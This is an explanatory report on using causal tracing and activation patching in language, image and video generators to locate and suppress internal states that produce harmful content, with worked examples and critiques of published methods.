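# Causal intervention as a safety tool for generative models: finding and neutralising the internal states that produce harmful content

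## How generative models produce text, images and video, and where one can intervene

A generative model is a neural network that produces new text, images, sound or video, usually in response to a written prompt. To turn the prompt into an output, the model computes millions of intermediate numbers. Causal intervention means changing some of those numbers while the model runs and measuring how the output changes. Safety researchers use it to find which internal states a harmful output depends on, and to alter those states so that the output does not appear.

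A weight is a number that is fixed by training and stays the same for every prompt. An activation is a value, or a list of values (a vector), that the network computes while it processes one input. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how weights and activations produce behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and ask whether understanding how a model works makes it safer.

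### Language models

In its basic training, a language model learns one task, which is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a stretch of text (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). To write a paragraph, the model predicts a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

Most current language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of similar layers. The model first converts each token into a vector. That vector is the starting point of the residual stream, a running state that the model keeps for each token position. Every layer adds something to it:

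state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Since layers only add, the state at any depth equals the original token vector plus the contributions of all earlier components. (This sum omits a rescaling step called normalisation, which Barez and colleagues treat as a detail that can mostly be folded into the neighbouring weights.) The additive structure makes the transformer convenient for intervention, because one can remove or swap a single component's contribution without changing the other terms in that sum. However, later layers will then compute from a different input and may respond in unintended ways.

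The attention part of a layer moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It multiplies one token's query by the keys of the others, divides the results by the square root of the number of dimensions in the key vectors, and converts them into weights that sum to one. The head's output for that token is the weighted sum of the values. In a language model, a head can draw only on the current position and the ones before it (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025).

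The other part of the layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time. Researchers associate it with transforming information and recalling facts. After the last layer, the model converts the final state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

A neuron is a single value inside such a network. Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that people would consider unrelated, so researchers often look for features instead. A feature is a pattern across many neurons that corresponds to one concept, and it is usually a direction in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues include a causal condition in their definition, so a feature's activation must affect how the model expresses the concept as well as predict it.

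### Images from noise

Most image and video generators that researchers study from the inside work by diffusion. In training, a computer takes a real image, mixes it with random noise, and trains a network to predict the noise. Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling The REINS*, give the usual mixing rule, in which *a* shrinks from nearly one to nearly zero as the noise takes over:

noisy version = √a × clean version + √(1 − a) × noise

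Generation runs the process backwards. The model starts from pure noise and passes it through the same network repeatedly. In each pass, called a denoising step, the model predicts the noise component and removes part of it. Many newer models use a variant called flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity, the direction of travel along the path between data and noise. *Anchored Video Generation* (2025) describes flow matching as a continuous generalisation of step-by-step denoising, but in practice the model still takes a limited number of steps. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) used 28 steps for FLUX.1[dev], an image generator with 12 billion weights, and four for its faster relative FLUX.1[schnell].

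These models seldom work on pixels directly. An autoencoder first compresses the image into a smaller grid of vectors, called the latent, and later converts the finished latent back into pixels. *KVAE-3.0* (2026) traces the growth of these vectors from 4 values per grid position in the original Stable Diffusion to 16 in FLUX.1 and 32 in FLUX.2.

A text encoder, which is a separate network, converts the prompt into vectors. FLUX.1 has two text encoders. T5 supplies a vector for each token of the prompt. The text half of the CLIP model supplies a single vector for the whole prompt, which FLUX.1 combines with the current step number and uses to adjust the computation in every block (image researchers' term for a layer). If an intervention changes only the token vectors, the prompt can still influence the image through the CLIP vector. Konovalova and colleagues alter both.

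Many generators then strengthen the influence of the prompt by classifier-free guidance. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and combines them:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

With *w* equal to one, the guided prediction is the same as the prediction with the prompt. Larger values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes. Guidance complicates any intervention because the network runs twice per step. If an edit shifts both predictions by *d*, the guided prediction also moves by *d*, but if it shifts only the prediction with the prompt, the guided prediction moves by *w* times *d*. Kundu and colleagues therefore require the same change in both runs.

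### U-Nets and diffusion transformers

The denoising network has changed in recent years, and many older safety methods depended on its previous form. Early text-to-image diffusion models mostly used a U-Net, a largely convolutional network that processes an image at several scales. In a U-Net, text reaches the image through separate cross-attention layers, where image positions supply the queries and prompt tokens supply the keys and values. Self-attention and convolution relate parts of the image to each other. The cross-attention layers were therefore an obvious place to interfere with the meaning of a word.

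A diffusion transformer replaces the U-Net with transformer blocks. Many diffusion transformers put text and image tokens into one sequence and run a single attention operation over it. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this for FLUX.1, where a picture of 512 by 512 pixels gives 1,024 image tokens alongside 512 text tokens. Each head computes a square table of attention weights among all 1,536 tokens. The table has four parts, for text attending to text, text to image, image to text and image to image. The image-to-text part serves the same purpose as cross-attention in the U-Net, but it is normalised together with the image-to-image part, so reducing the weight on a word increases the weight on everything else.

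In the first 19 of FLUX.1's 57 blocks, text and image have separate residual streams that interact through attention. In the remaining 38, they form one stream and share weights.

Zhang and colleagues argue that methods built around separate cross-attention fail to transfer to this design. That seems right for FLUX.1, but not for every diffusion transformer. *RGBX-Next* (2026) describes Wan 2.1 as a video diffusion transformer in which the prompt enters through cross-attention, whereas HunyuanVideo 1.5 processes text and visual tokens jointly, according to *FrameForge* (2026). Researchers therefore cannot infer where a model processes the prompt just from knowing that it is a diffusion transformer.

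### Video as tokens in space and time

Video generators add a time dimension to the same design. *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) divides the typical system into a compression module, a generative backbone, and a conditioning module that supplies the prompt or other controls. The compression module matters most for intervention because it determines what a single internal state corresponds to.

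Wan's autoencoder encodes the first frame separately and compresses each following group of four frames into one time position. *Which Pretraining Paradigm Better Serves Spatial Intelligence?* (2026) gives the example of an 81-frame clip, which becomes 1 + 80/4 = 21 time positions. Wan 2.1 also shrinks height and width by a factor of eight, and the transformer then turns each two-by-two patch of the result into a token. At 832 by 480 pixels, this gives 52 × 30 tokens for each time position, or 32,760 for the clip. Each token covers 16 by 16 pixels over four frames, except in the first time position, where it covers a single frame.

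HunyuanVideo 1.5 and one version of Wan 2.2 compress more, shrinking height and width by a factor of 16 and time by a factor of four. *GRACE* (2026) points out that the number of tokens depends on the spatial compression, the temporal compression and the patch size together. A token in one video model may therefore cover a quite different amount of video from a token in another. In all of these models, only the tokens for the first frame belong to a single frame, so an intervention on one time position will normally affect several frames at once.

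Models also differ in the order in which they produce frames. *VIGOR* (2026) distinguishes bidirectional generators, which denoise the whole clip together and let every token attend to every other, from causal ones, which generate frames in sequence. In a bidirectional model, the end of a clip can influence the beginning, so someone tracing the origin of a violent act in the last second cannot assume that the cause lies in earlier frames.

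### Places to intervene

The table lists the main places where researchers make changes.

| Place | What it contains | What a change there affects |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | The prompt as vectors, before any image exists | Whatever depends on the wording, but not content that enters another way, such as through a reference image |
| Layer output | The residual stream after one layer: the input plus all earlier contributions | Every later layer |
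| Attention head | A set of weights over tokens and the information that moves along them | One route by which information passes between tokens |
| Neuron | A single value, which may respond to several concepts | Every concept that uses the neuron |
| Feature | A pattern across neurons that corresponds to one concept, if the method for finding it has worked | That concept and any others whose patterns overlap with it |
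| Weight | A fixed number, with no information about the current prompt | Every prompt given to that copy of the model |
| Denoising step | One pass through the network, with all of its activations | Mostly overall content and coarse motion in early steps, and local appearance in late ones |

Heads sit inside blocks, and every block runs at each denoising step, so the possible places to intervene multiply. FLUX.1[dev] has 57 blocks with 24 heads each, or 1,368 heads, and 28 steps give 38,304 combinations of head and step for a single picture. Testing each combination separately over many prompts would take a great deal of computation, which is why researchers are interested in localisation, the search for the layers, heads, neurons, directions or steps on which a given kind of output depends.

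Small differences in where one intervenes can matter. Konovalova and colleagues compare a block's output with its update, the part that the block itself adds. Suppose a researcher runs a model on two prompts, one with an unwanted concept and one without, and copies a block's update from the safe run into the unsafe run. The block's output is then the unsafe incoming state plus the safe update, so it still contains everything unsafe that earlier blocks contributed. Copying the whole output replaces both parts, which makes it the stronger choice for suppressing a concept. It is less informative about location, because the researcher cannot tell from a successful copy whether this block or an earlier one produced the relevant difference.

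Whoever runs a model controls whether its activations are altered. A company that runs a model on its own servers can alter them each time someone submits a prompt, but people who download the weights can run the model without the code that does this. Konovalova and colleagues say that their method suits hosted models and does not remove the concept from the weights. An edit to the weights is at least included in the file that people download.

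### What counts as harmful

None of these methods can target "harm" in general. Somebody has to decide which outputs are unacceptable and count them. Zhang and colleagues call risky content an operational concept that whoever deploys the model defines by policy. Theirs covers sexual content, disturbing or dangerous imagery (blood, horror, weapons and drugs) and the imitation of "copyrighted" artistic styles. The artists in that last group include Rembrandt and Caravaggio, whose paintings are long out of copyright, so the category reflects a choice of benchmark more than legal status.

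Researchers usually do the counting with a classifier, a second network that scores each output. In Kundu and colleagues' definition for video, the classifier gives each clip a safety score between zero and one, and the clip counts as safe if its score exceeds a chosen threshold. For nudity in images, many researchers use NudeNet, a detector of body parts. Zhang and colleagues set its threshold at 0.7 and Konovalova and colleagues at 0.6, so the same pictures could produce different counts in the two papers.

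Scores also depend on which body parts a study treats as sexual. Before any defence is applied, bellies, armpits and feet make up about 44% of what Zhang and colleagues count as sexual content in the output of FLUX.1[dev], so a method could improve its score considerably by covering bellies. The paper's main measure, the risk rate, is the number of risky images after a defence divided by the number before it. A risk rate of 46% therefore means that 46% as many risky images remain, not that 46% of all images are risky.

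### Filters, and what an internal intervention would add

Commercial services rely heavily on filters around the model. A prompt filter checks the request before generation begins, and an output filter checks the result before the user gets it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a sequence of such checks. A language model first refuses requests that violate policy. A second model, which can process both text and pictures, then examines everything that goes into the image generator, including any uploaded picture, and the image that comes out.

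OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With the model GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of these prompts led to a safe image, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden image that would have reached the user. The share that led to a safe image was 83.1% for violence but only 10.4% for sexual content, where the filters blocked 89.1% and so provided most of the protection. These figures come from a fixed set of difficult prompts with automated labels, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use.

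Video gives filters more to check. OpenAI's Sora 2, introduced in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) and discontinued in April 2026, used classifiers on prompts, output frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of the scenes. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026), from the video company Runway, notes that a frame that looks harmless alone may be a problem in the context of the whole clip. Live generation makes this harder because the user watches the video before a filter can check all of it. Runway sends frames to a classifier during the stream, and reviews take under half a second on average. In Runway's tests, borderline prompts still sometimes briefly showed prohibited content before the stream stopped.

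Kundu and colleagues say that adversarial prompts "trivially" bypass external filters. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure of about 1%, at least for a large company's hosted system and a fixed set of attacks. The criticism applies much better to open-weight models, because users run the software themselves and can leave the filter out.

An internal intervention would act on the content while the model is generating it. Zhang and colleagues point to prompts whose individual words are ambiguous and become risky only in combination. A word list will miss these prompts, but the combination may still leave a recognisable trace inside the generator. Intervening during generation could also turn a forbidden picture into an acceptable one, whereas an output filter can only discard the picture after the computation is done. Whether this works well enough to justify the loss of quality has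 to be tested, and it depends on finding an internal state that actually controls the harmful content.

### Why correlation is not enough

A car's speedometer needle follows the car's speed closely, so someone who watched only the needle could tell when the driver was speeding. Holding the needle down would not slow the car, because the needle indicates speed but does not cause it. The flow of fuel is a cause, so cutting the fuel line would certainly bring the speed down, but this is a bad way to enforce a speed limit because the car could no longer be driven at all.

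One can make three separate claims about an internal state of a generative model: that it carries information about harm, that it causes harm, and that changing it is a good defence. Evidence for one does not establish the next.

Researchers usually test the first claim with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. If a probe can predict from some layer's activations whether the output will be violent, that layer contains information about violence, but the rest of the network may not use it. For this reason, Barez and colleagues classify probing as correlational and say that a targeted intervention has to follow.

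Kundu and colleagues found a version of this gap in video generators, where the most informative layers were not the best place to intervene. The statistical link between activations and the safe or unsafe label grew stronger with depth and was strongest in the last layers. But steering, which here meant adding a fixed vector to the activations to push the output towards safe content, worked best at about half depth. The researchers' explanation is that too little computation remains after a very late layer for a change there to affect the result.

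In a well-known experiment that Beckmann and Queloz discuss, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, and for pictures of it. The feature reached its highest values only for that bridge. These findings were correlational. The researchers then intervened by holding the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When they asked the model about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." This is good evidence that the feature can drive what the model writes, but weaker evidence about its role in normal operation, because the model would not reach ten times the maximum by itself. Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another, avoids part of that problem by using values the model has produced.

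## How causal tracing and activation patching work

In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on one input and stores its activations, runs it on a second input that leads to a different output, and then repeats the second run with one stored activation copied in. If the output moves towards the output for the first input, the copied activation carries information that contributes to the difference between the two outputs.

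Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which the second input is a damaged version of the first. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise against the name in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, because some researchers use it only when the damage is random noise, while others use it whenever activations are copied from an intact run into a damaged one.

### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know which parts of an image generator make it depict violence.

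1. Choose a minimal pair, meaning two prompts that differ only in the feature under study. "Two men fighting in a bar" and "two men talking in a bar" differ in one word. The prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other.
2. Run the model on the first prompt and store its activations. This is the clean run.
3. Run the model on the second prompt and record the output. This is the corrupted run.
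4. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its stored value from the clean run. Later layers compute as usual from the altered state. This is the patched run.
5. Measure how far the output has moved.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every state of interest, and the whole procedure for many pairs of prompts.

With an image generator, all three runs must also start from the same random noise, because different noise would itself change the picture. The "clean" run is the one that shows the behaviour under study, so in safety research it is often the harmful one.

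Three quantities summarise the result:

total effect = clean output − corrupted output

indirect effect = patched output − corrupted output

normalised indirect effect = indirect effect ÷ total effect

"Output" in these formulas is a single number, such as the probability of a word or a classifier's score for a picture. A normalised effect of zero means the patch changed nothing, and one means it fully restored the clean output. The value can be negative if the state suppresses the behaviour, and it can exceed one if the patch pushes the output past its clean value.

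### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a classifier gives each picture a harm score between 0 and 1. The picture from the "fighting" prompt scores 0.90 and the picture from the "talking" prompt scores 0.10, so the total effect is 0.80. When the researcher copies the output of one block from the fighting run into the talking run, the talking run's score rises to 0.66. The indirect effect is 0.66 − 0.10 = 0.56, so the block recovers 0.56 ÷ 0.80 = 70% of the total effect.

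The researcher then patches in the other direction, copying the same block's output from the talking run into the fighting run. The score falls from 0.90 to 0.30, which closes 75% of the gap between the two runs.

Copying the harmful state into the harmless run tests whether that state is enough to produce violence, since everything else in the run comes from the harmless prompt. Copying the harmless state into the harmful run tests whether the harmful state is necessary. If the violence disappears, the rest of the network could not produce it without that state, even with a harmful prompt. The second test matters more for building a defence, because a defence also has to work while the prompt and all the other states are harmful.

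Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions denoising and noising. Because "denoising" means something else in diffusion models, this report uses "restoring patch" and "disrupting patch" instead. They stress that the two directions are not symmetric, and show why with two small hypothetical circuits (sets of components that together carry out a task). The behaviour needs both component A and component B in the first circuit, but either is enough in the second.

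| Circuit | Restoring patch on A alone | Disrupting patch on A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The behaviour disappears |
| Needs only one of A and B | The behaviour returns | No effect, because B still works |

If a patch does not change the output, the patched component may still matter. In a circuit that needs both A and B, restoring only A has no effect even though A is essential. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, therefore overstates the conclusion when it says that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

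Redundancy of this kind occurs in real models. When researchers disable certain attention heads in a language model, later heads partly compensate. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, this compensation replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so a disrupting patch would have shown only about 30% of the original component's effect. A researcher looking for the source of harmful content could therefore underestimate a component's role.

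A restoring patch with a strong effect can also mislead, because the copied state includes the work of earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head moves information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, even though the model also needs the head to produce it. Researchers separate such contributions with path patching, which lets a patch affect only one chosen later component instead of everything downstream.

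### Where the method came from

The idea behind causal tracing and activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for working out how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. In an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a drug taken for a disease causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect one through the aspirin.

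In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this to gender bias in language models, with neurons and attention heads in the role of the aspirin. Given "The nurse said that", a model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaced "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% for "he" and 2.4% for "she", a ratio of 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1 ÷ 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

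Researchers then split the effect of changing the word into a direct and an indirect part for each mediator. The natural direct effect is the change in the model's output when the word changes but the mediator keeps its original value. The natural indirect effect is the change in output when the word stays the same but the mediator takes the value it would have had with the other word. Researchers can measure these effects directly because a language model can process both versions of a sentence, and also a mixture of the two that would never occur naturally. Medical researchers can't do this, because they can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

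In GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, Vig and colleagues needed to change only 10 heads to match the effect of changing all 144. The other 134 may still have had effects, because many heads reduced the total and offset increases from others. As a control, they measured a copy of the model with random, untrained weights. Its total effect on sentences about professions was 0.12, compared with 112.28 in the trained model.

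Causal tracing became widely known through *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The paper tested GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and is very small by current standards, but many later studies followed the same design. The researchers collected 1,000 facts that the model completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the token vectors, using ten noise samples per prompt. On average, the probability of the correct word fell from 27.0% to 8.47%. The paper reports this drop, called the total effect, as 18.6 percentage points.

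The team then restored one state at a time. States at the last token of the prompt had large effects in late layers, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them. The team also found strong effects much earlier, at the last token of the subject. Restoring only that token's state at layer 15 gave an average indirect effect of 8.7 points, almost half of the total effect.

To see what produced this early peak, Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and only 1.6 for attention. Both figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect. The team then restored an early state while holding that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The effect of restoring states in the lowest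 layers vanished, so it had passed through the MLPs.

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject. They then changed individual facts by editing the weights of one such layer. However, a strong causal tracing effect at a layer does not by itself show that an edit will work best there.

### Choices that change the answer

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) repeated several well-known experiments with different settings and found that the settings could change which components looked important.

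Researchers can corrupt a prompt by adding noise or by substituting a similar prompt. Noise is easy to apply to any prompt, but it gives the model an input unlike anything in its training. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The patching effect's peak in the middle MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise, and it hardly stood out with swapped subjects. Zhang and Nanda do not call the noise results illusory, and swapping gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in another model. Still, Meng and colleagues' finding that these layers matter for factual recall looks much less clear-cut when subjects are swapped.

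Zhang and Nanda also looked for a reason why swapping names and adding noise give different results. GPT-2 small correctly completes the sentence "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified "name mover" heads that copy the name to the output, and other heads that steer them away from the repeated name. On intact sentences, the name movers placed 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When the names were swapped, they behaved the same way with the names' roles exchanged. When noise was added, they placed 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the steering heads then brought back the full effect in the swapped sentences but only about half of it in the noisy ones. The noise had evidently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. Both pairs of researchers prefer swapped prompts.

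The choice of corrupted prompt matters because patching finds only the states that deal with the difference between the two prompts. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) says that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". That study of multiple-choice questions uses two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that swaps the correct answer's letter and one that swaps its content. In the sentence about John and Mary, Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers when they altered the second "John", but almost every technique found all three when they altered the first "John" and "Mary".

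This choice matters a great deal for violence. "Fighting" and "talking" differ in violence, but also in posture and amount of movement, so a trace between them could identify a block that controls vigorous movement in general. Comparing "fighting" with "dancing" would reduce those other differences. A careful study would use several substitutes and look for states that matter in all of the comparisons.

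A controlled substitute is harder to make when the input is a picture. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, studied models that answer questions about images. They used editing software to change one object, attribute or relation while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. They inspected the edits by hand and discarded about 10%. They also kept only cases in which the model answered correctly for the original picture and wrongly for the edited one. This guarantees a difference in the model's answers to explain, but the results then describe only inputs on which the edit caused an error.

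Instead of copying an activation from another run, a researcher can set it to zero or to its average over many inputs, which is called ablation. Ablation shows whether a component matters for the output, but not which aspect of the prompt it matters for. For example, removing a component that handles grammar will damage the answer to a factual question. Zero is also an arbitrary value that the component may never produce in normal use. An average is somewhat more natural. Wang and colleagues replace a head's output with the mean output of the other heads in the same layer, so they don't have to patch every head token by token.

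In the factual-recall experiment, Zhang and Nanda compared patching a window of adjacent MLP layers together with patching each layer separately and adding up the effects. For windows of three, five and ten layers, patching together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum. The layers may do something together that none of them does alone, or the wider patch may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. In either case, the effect should be attributed to the whole window, not to its middle layer. They recommend starting with single layers.

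A language model gives tokens scores called logits, which it converts to probabilities. A change in a logit affects the probability most when the probability is far from 0 and 1. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Like Zhang and Nanda, they therefore prefer to measure a patch's effect by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one.

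Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also miss components that work against the behaviour. Zhang and Nanda looked for two heads in GPT-2 small known to lower the score of the right name. After the swap, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one of the heads lowered it by 0.022, which was too little for the head to be detected. They found both heads when they measured the logit difference instead.

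The harm score in the worked example has the same defect because it is limited to the range from 0 to 1. It starts at 0.90 in the fighting run, so disrupting a block that normally suppresses violence could raise it by at most 0.10. A yes-or-no verdict is worse, since a state can have a substantial effect without moving the output across the threshold. The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that simply damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual scores and using several measures.

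### Controls

Overwriting part of a network might change the output regardless of what replaces it. The simplest check is to patch a run with its own activations, which should change nothing. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a language model to avoid something can backfire, patches 250 prompts layer by layer and confirms that, without any patch, the procedure reproduces the original probability exactly. This check catches programming errors, but it cannot show that an effect comes from the meaning of the copied state.

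To check whether an effect comes from the disturbance of patching itself, researchers copy activations from an unrelated input. If this random donor restores the behaviour as well as the matched one does, the disturbance is the cause. Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, used self-patches, random donors and shuffled donors as controls in a study of models that agree with absurd statements about pictures. In 420 trials, copying activations from a run with the right answer corrected about 23% of the wrong answers, and Thube reports that the effects held up against these controls. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends patching in unrelated states, along with ablation, path patching and testing on prompts not used in the search. It warns that a value from a clean run may not fit into a corrupted context.

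In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 sets of three short Python programs in which a comment or name either agreed with the code or contradicted it, such as "odd" where the code tested for even numbers. All versions had matching tokens. They patched four language models in both directions and counted a state as relevant if it recovered at least 0.3 of the gap.

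The normalised effect is unreliable when the clean and corrupted outputs are almost the same, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero and a trivial change looks like a large recovery. Abdelsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without pairs whose gap was below 0.10 logits. Similarly, an analysis using a harm score should leave out, or report separately, prompts that produced hardly any harm to begin with.

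In models with 28 or 32 layers, patching had its strongest effect around layer 2 at the edited words, around layers 10 and 11 at a few intermediate tokens, and around layers 23 to 26 at the final token. The median best recovery was about 1.0 at both the edited words and the final token. Neither figure is informative on its own, because replacing the edited word's state at the very start is nearly the same as changing the prompt, and replacing the last state before the output is nearly the same as replacing the answer. The main finding is the recovery of 0.52 at the intermediate tokens. That figure is somewhat inflated, because it takes the best of about 30 layers in each run, and the maximum of many measurements tends to be high.

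Any such recovery score is an average over particular prompts, donors and components. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes this explicit by treating a patching result as an average over a stated population of intervention tests. A block that recovers 0.70 on average over a hundred bar-fight prompts may recover much less on a battlefield prompt.

### When several states act together

Most studies patch one place at a time and then describe how the places work together. Suppose that in the worked example a second block, patched alone, also recovers 0.70 of the gap. The two effects cannot add up to 1.40, because the harm score cannot exceed 1, which corresponds to a recovery of 1.125. The blocks may be alternative routes to the same result, or the later one may just pass on what the earlier one supplied, but single patches cannot show which.

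*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one component at a time can leave the interactions between components unclear. Suppose component A feeds into a later component B. When a researcher patches A, B recomputes its output. When the researcher patches B, A keeps its original value. Neither experiment shows what a given change in B would do after A has changed, so two different accounts of the mechanism can fit all the single-patch data and still predict different joint effects. For simple linear connections and a class of cubic formulas, the paper proves that single patches miss 30.0% of the dimensions of possible mechanisms with two components and 71.4% with five. The problem was less extreme in 185 runs with three language models, where single patches always gave some evidence about every mechanism in the tested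 class, but often very weak evidence about interactions.

Their remedy is to measure four combinations:

interaction = output with both changed − output with only A changed − output with only B changed + output with neither changed

In the run where only A changes, the researcher has to hold B at its original output, which an ordinary patch does not do. If the effects of A and B are additive, the result is zero. Kadu and colleagues applied the test to the heads in GPT-2 small that handle John and Mary. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. For this pair, the usual assumption of additivity caused little error on average, although the largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4%. Because the researchers fixed the later head's output, they tested only how the two heads' effects combine in the model's output. The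 result may not hold for other circuits, but the test needs only two extra measurements per combination and is worth running before suppressing several blocks at once.

### Faster estimates from gradients

Exact patching requires a separate run for every state. A ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, gives 480 layer outputs. With ten noise samples, tracing them all takes 4,800 patched runs for one fact and 4.8 million for a thousand facts. Patching individual heads or neurons takes even more runs.

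Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. The gradient of the output measure gives, for every activation, the rate at which the measure changes when that activation changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all these rates together. The estimate is then:

estimated effect = gradient × (replacement activation − current activation)

For a vector, one multiplies corresponding entries and adds the products. Computing the whole map takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, regardless of how many states it covers.

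The estimate assumes the rate stays constant over the whole change. In the worked example, suppose the harm score is an S-shaped (logistic) function of some internal quantity, and the patch shifts this quantity enough to raise the score from 0.10 to 0.66. The curve is shallow at 0.10, so extending its slope in a straight line predicts a rise of only 0.26. The estimated recovery is 0.32 instead of 0.70, and the researcher might overlook the block.

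Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. Earlier corrections had used the curvature of the component itself. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times as large and had almost no correlation with it. They add that downstream curvature to the estimate:

corrected estimate = first estimate + ½ × curvature along the change × (size of the change)²

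In the invented example, the added term is about 0.29 and the corrected rise is about 0.55, close to the true 0.56. The correction can overshoot for large changes, so Zhang and Wang also offer a version that divides the change into several small steps. With five steps, this version reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights.

The ratio of the correction to the first estimate also indicates whether that estimate is reliable. If the ratio is near or above one, as it is here, the estimate is unreliable. Zhang and Wang propose screening all components with the method that takes less compute, flagging those with a high ratio, and correcting only these. This should work well if the errors are concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found this pattern in GPT-2, where four components accounted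 for 80% of the error, and used a small number of exact patches to correct the other estimates.

The shortcut is more reliable in some models than in others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compared estimated and exact effects in two systems that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Both generate movements with a diffusion transformer trained by flow matching, so they are closer to image and video generators than a language model is. The estimates closely followed the exact effects in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5, so they are a poor guide on their own to which of π0.5's layers matter. A researcher who uses gradients to search a video generator would therefore need to check a sample of states by exact patching, including some that the estimate ranks low.

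## Whether the located state is the right place to intervene

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing results fact by fact and found almost no connection between the strength of the tracing effect at a layer and the success of an edit there. Meng and colleagues had earlier changed targeted facts by editing a middle MLP layer, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place to edit.

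### Tracing effects and edit success

The study used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, the researchers measured how much of the lost probability came back when they restored the MLP outputs around a given layer, five layers at a time. Separately, they edited the fact at each of nine layers with ROME, Meng and colleagues' editing method, which alters one weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of that answer:

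rewrite score = (probability after the edit − probability before) ÷ (1 − probability before)

Facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer were generally not easier to edit there, as they should have been if tracing identified the best place to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

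Those two percentages overstate the case against tracing, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact, which is the closest to removing harmful content. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of the clearest links between tracing results and editing success appeared in a task they had designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject.

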